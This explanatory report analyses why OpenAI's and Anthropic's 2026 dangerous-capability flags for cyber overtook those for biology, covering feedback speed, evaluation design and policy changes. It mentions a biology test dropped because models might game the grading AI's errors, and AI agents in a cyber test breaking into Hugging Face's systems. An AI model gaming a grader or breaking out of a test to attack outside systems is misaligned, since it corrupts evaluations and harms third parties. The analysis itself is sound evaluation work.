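| September | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2 | Safeguards on the public version | Below Anthropic's threshold |
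| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

### Did cyber overtake biology because software gives faster feedback?

None of the five explanations directly predicts that cyber would overtake biology, but a sixth might. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly. A computer can check within moments whether an attack on a test program succeeded, but someone has to test a new protein in a laboratory to see whether it works.

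Computers can check cyberattacks far faster than laboratories can run experiments. If a computer needs one minute to check an attack, a thousand computers can check 1.44 million attempts a day. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments at once, each lasting 30 days, gets about three results a day. These numbers are assumed, but no plausible numbers would make the laboratory as fast.

Fast feedback also makes testing easier. ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's cyber tests, has 869 challenges that a company can run again on every new model. A model passes only if it retrieves a hidden piece of information from the target and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. For the new biology tests, OpenAI needed unpublished results from collaborators. One test required measuring 411 altered versions of one protein, and another required taking daily samples for 30 days.

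A test that OpenAI dropped shows why biologists can't simply replace the laboratory with software. Models designed pieces of DNA, and another AI system predicted how well the DNA would work. OpenAI worried that a model could score higher by copying that system's mistakes, without getting better at biology.

The pattern within biology fits too. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and found clear progress on work a model can do at a computer. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra's score on a test of pathogen knowledge hardly changed. In December, SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump, although OpenAI had just raised the model's rating for AI research.

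AI research also gives fairly quick feedback on small tasks, such as making a program run faster, but training a frontier model is slow and expensive. Progress in AI research should therefore be slower than in cyber and faster than in biology. OpenAI's ratings are consistent with this, but the autonomy and cyber flags are not directly comparable because the autonomy flag was only at High and the cyber flag was at Critical.

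Anthropic's July account of Claude Opus 5 is evidence against a simple version of this argument. Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, and that any cyber skill it had probably came from general improvement. Fast feedback on hacking exercises therefore can't be the direct cause of that model's skill. Fast feedback could still have contributed indirectly, because hacking depends heavily on programming, where feedback is also fast.

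Timing is a more serious problem for this argument, because software also gave faster feedback in 2025, yet OpenAI flagged biology first. The argument can explain the order of the flags in both 2025 and 2026 only if the lower biological threshold depended mainly on knowledge that models had already learned from text, while the upper one requires discoveries. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training similar models with equally fast feedback in both fields. The feedback explanation is also hard to separate from the measurement explanation, because the automatic checks that help a model learn to attack software also help its developer prove that it can.

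### How changes in rules and tests could produce the same pattern

Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, this version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. In 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as above a threshold unless its staff could convincingly show otherwise. A "much less clear judgment" about Mythos 5 might not have met that standard, in which case Anthropic might have raised an upper-tier biological flag in June, before OpenAI raised its upper-tier cyber flag.

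OpenAI also seems to have swapped its standards of proof for biology and cyber. In 2025, one weak result could keep a model below High in cyber but not in biology. In September 2026, biology had a fixed list of tests with numerical warning levels, and Astra stayed below Critical because it reached none of those levels. The cyber rating rested on a broader judgement, and OpenAI assigned it even though Irregular had not seen a successful attack on a fully hardened target.

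OpenAI may still have been right about both. Astra came nowhere near the warning level on several of the biology tests, and its successful attacks on real software were much stronger evidence of danger than any quiz. But a company that demanded as much proof of cyber risk as of biological risk might have waited longer to call Astra Critical.

Changes to the tests for AI research cast more doubt on the earlier results than on the latest flag. OpenAI has stopped using OpenAI-Proof Q&A because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. The company had relied partly on that test in February when it said GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly below High. The model's poor score may have partly reflected bad questions, so OpenAI had less reason for confidence than it thought. Still, GPT-6 Astra also fell short on the newer tests, which used more realistic research tasks.

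OpenAI has since made its decisions easier to follow. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed each rating from those it reports only for information. In biology, those reported only for information include a test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, as Turner describes. Abilities like this are closer to inventing a new threat than answering questions about known protocols is, but OpenAI still calls the test exploratory.

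### How well did the five explanations do?

The argument from written knowledge fits the 2026 flags reasonably well. Biology lost its lead once the threshold required something that no one had published, and Mythos 5.2 was much better at reviewing the literature than at recognising a new idea. However, the argument doesn't explain why cyber moved ahead, since unknown software flaws are not in the literature either.

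Long-horizon execution explains the timing of the cyber and autonomy flags better than it explains the order. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. By September, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, up from 27% for Sol, and was working unaided for more than a day on a single target. OpenAI raised its first autonomy flag soon afterwards. But if giving advice were always easier than working alone, some model should have reached Critical in biology by helping experts before Astra reached Critical in cyber, and none did. Helping an expert invent something is evidently much harder than helping a beginner follow a known method. The explanation therefore fits the lower biological threshold, where the method already exists, but not the upper one.

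The upper-tier flags did not come in the order that extra caution about biology would predict. Anthropic was uncertain in June and again in September whether a model had crossed CB-2, but treated neither model as having done so. OpenAI's first upper-tier flag was for cyber. It began as a precaution in August, but by September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Caution about biology shows up in the safeguards instead. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 handed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, even when they might be legitimate, so professional biologists could not yet rely on it. Anthropic accepted this considerable burden on its users without declaring that the model had reached the upper threshold. This also weakens the idea that companies flag biology readily because biological safeguards bother few people.

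The measurement explanation fits the upper tier only if developers now want more proof of danger before they flag a model than they did in 2025. Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's numerical warning levels provide some evidence of this in biology. If developers still flagged every danger they could not rule out, the difficulty of testing for new biological threats should have led to an early flag. That difficulty led to a flag in 2025 but not in 2026, so it can't determine the order of the flags by itself.

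Biology's loss of its lead also fits the idea that it had led only because developers looked there first. By 2026, OpenAI had tests for the upper tier in both biology and cyber. But it had also held a two-day workshop on the Critical threshold for biology with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and was preparing safeguards for models that might cross it. If preparation were enough to produce a flag, biology would have had a good chance of being flagged first again.

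A security incident may have made OpenAI more willing to raise a cyber flag. Shortly before OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was Critical, AI agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. But the incident can't explain why Astra solved ten times as many Sandbox Bench challenges as Sol.
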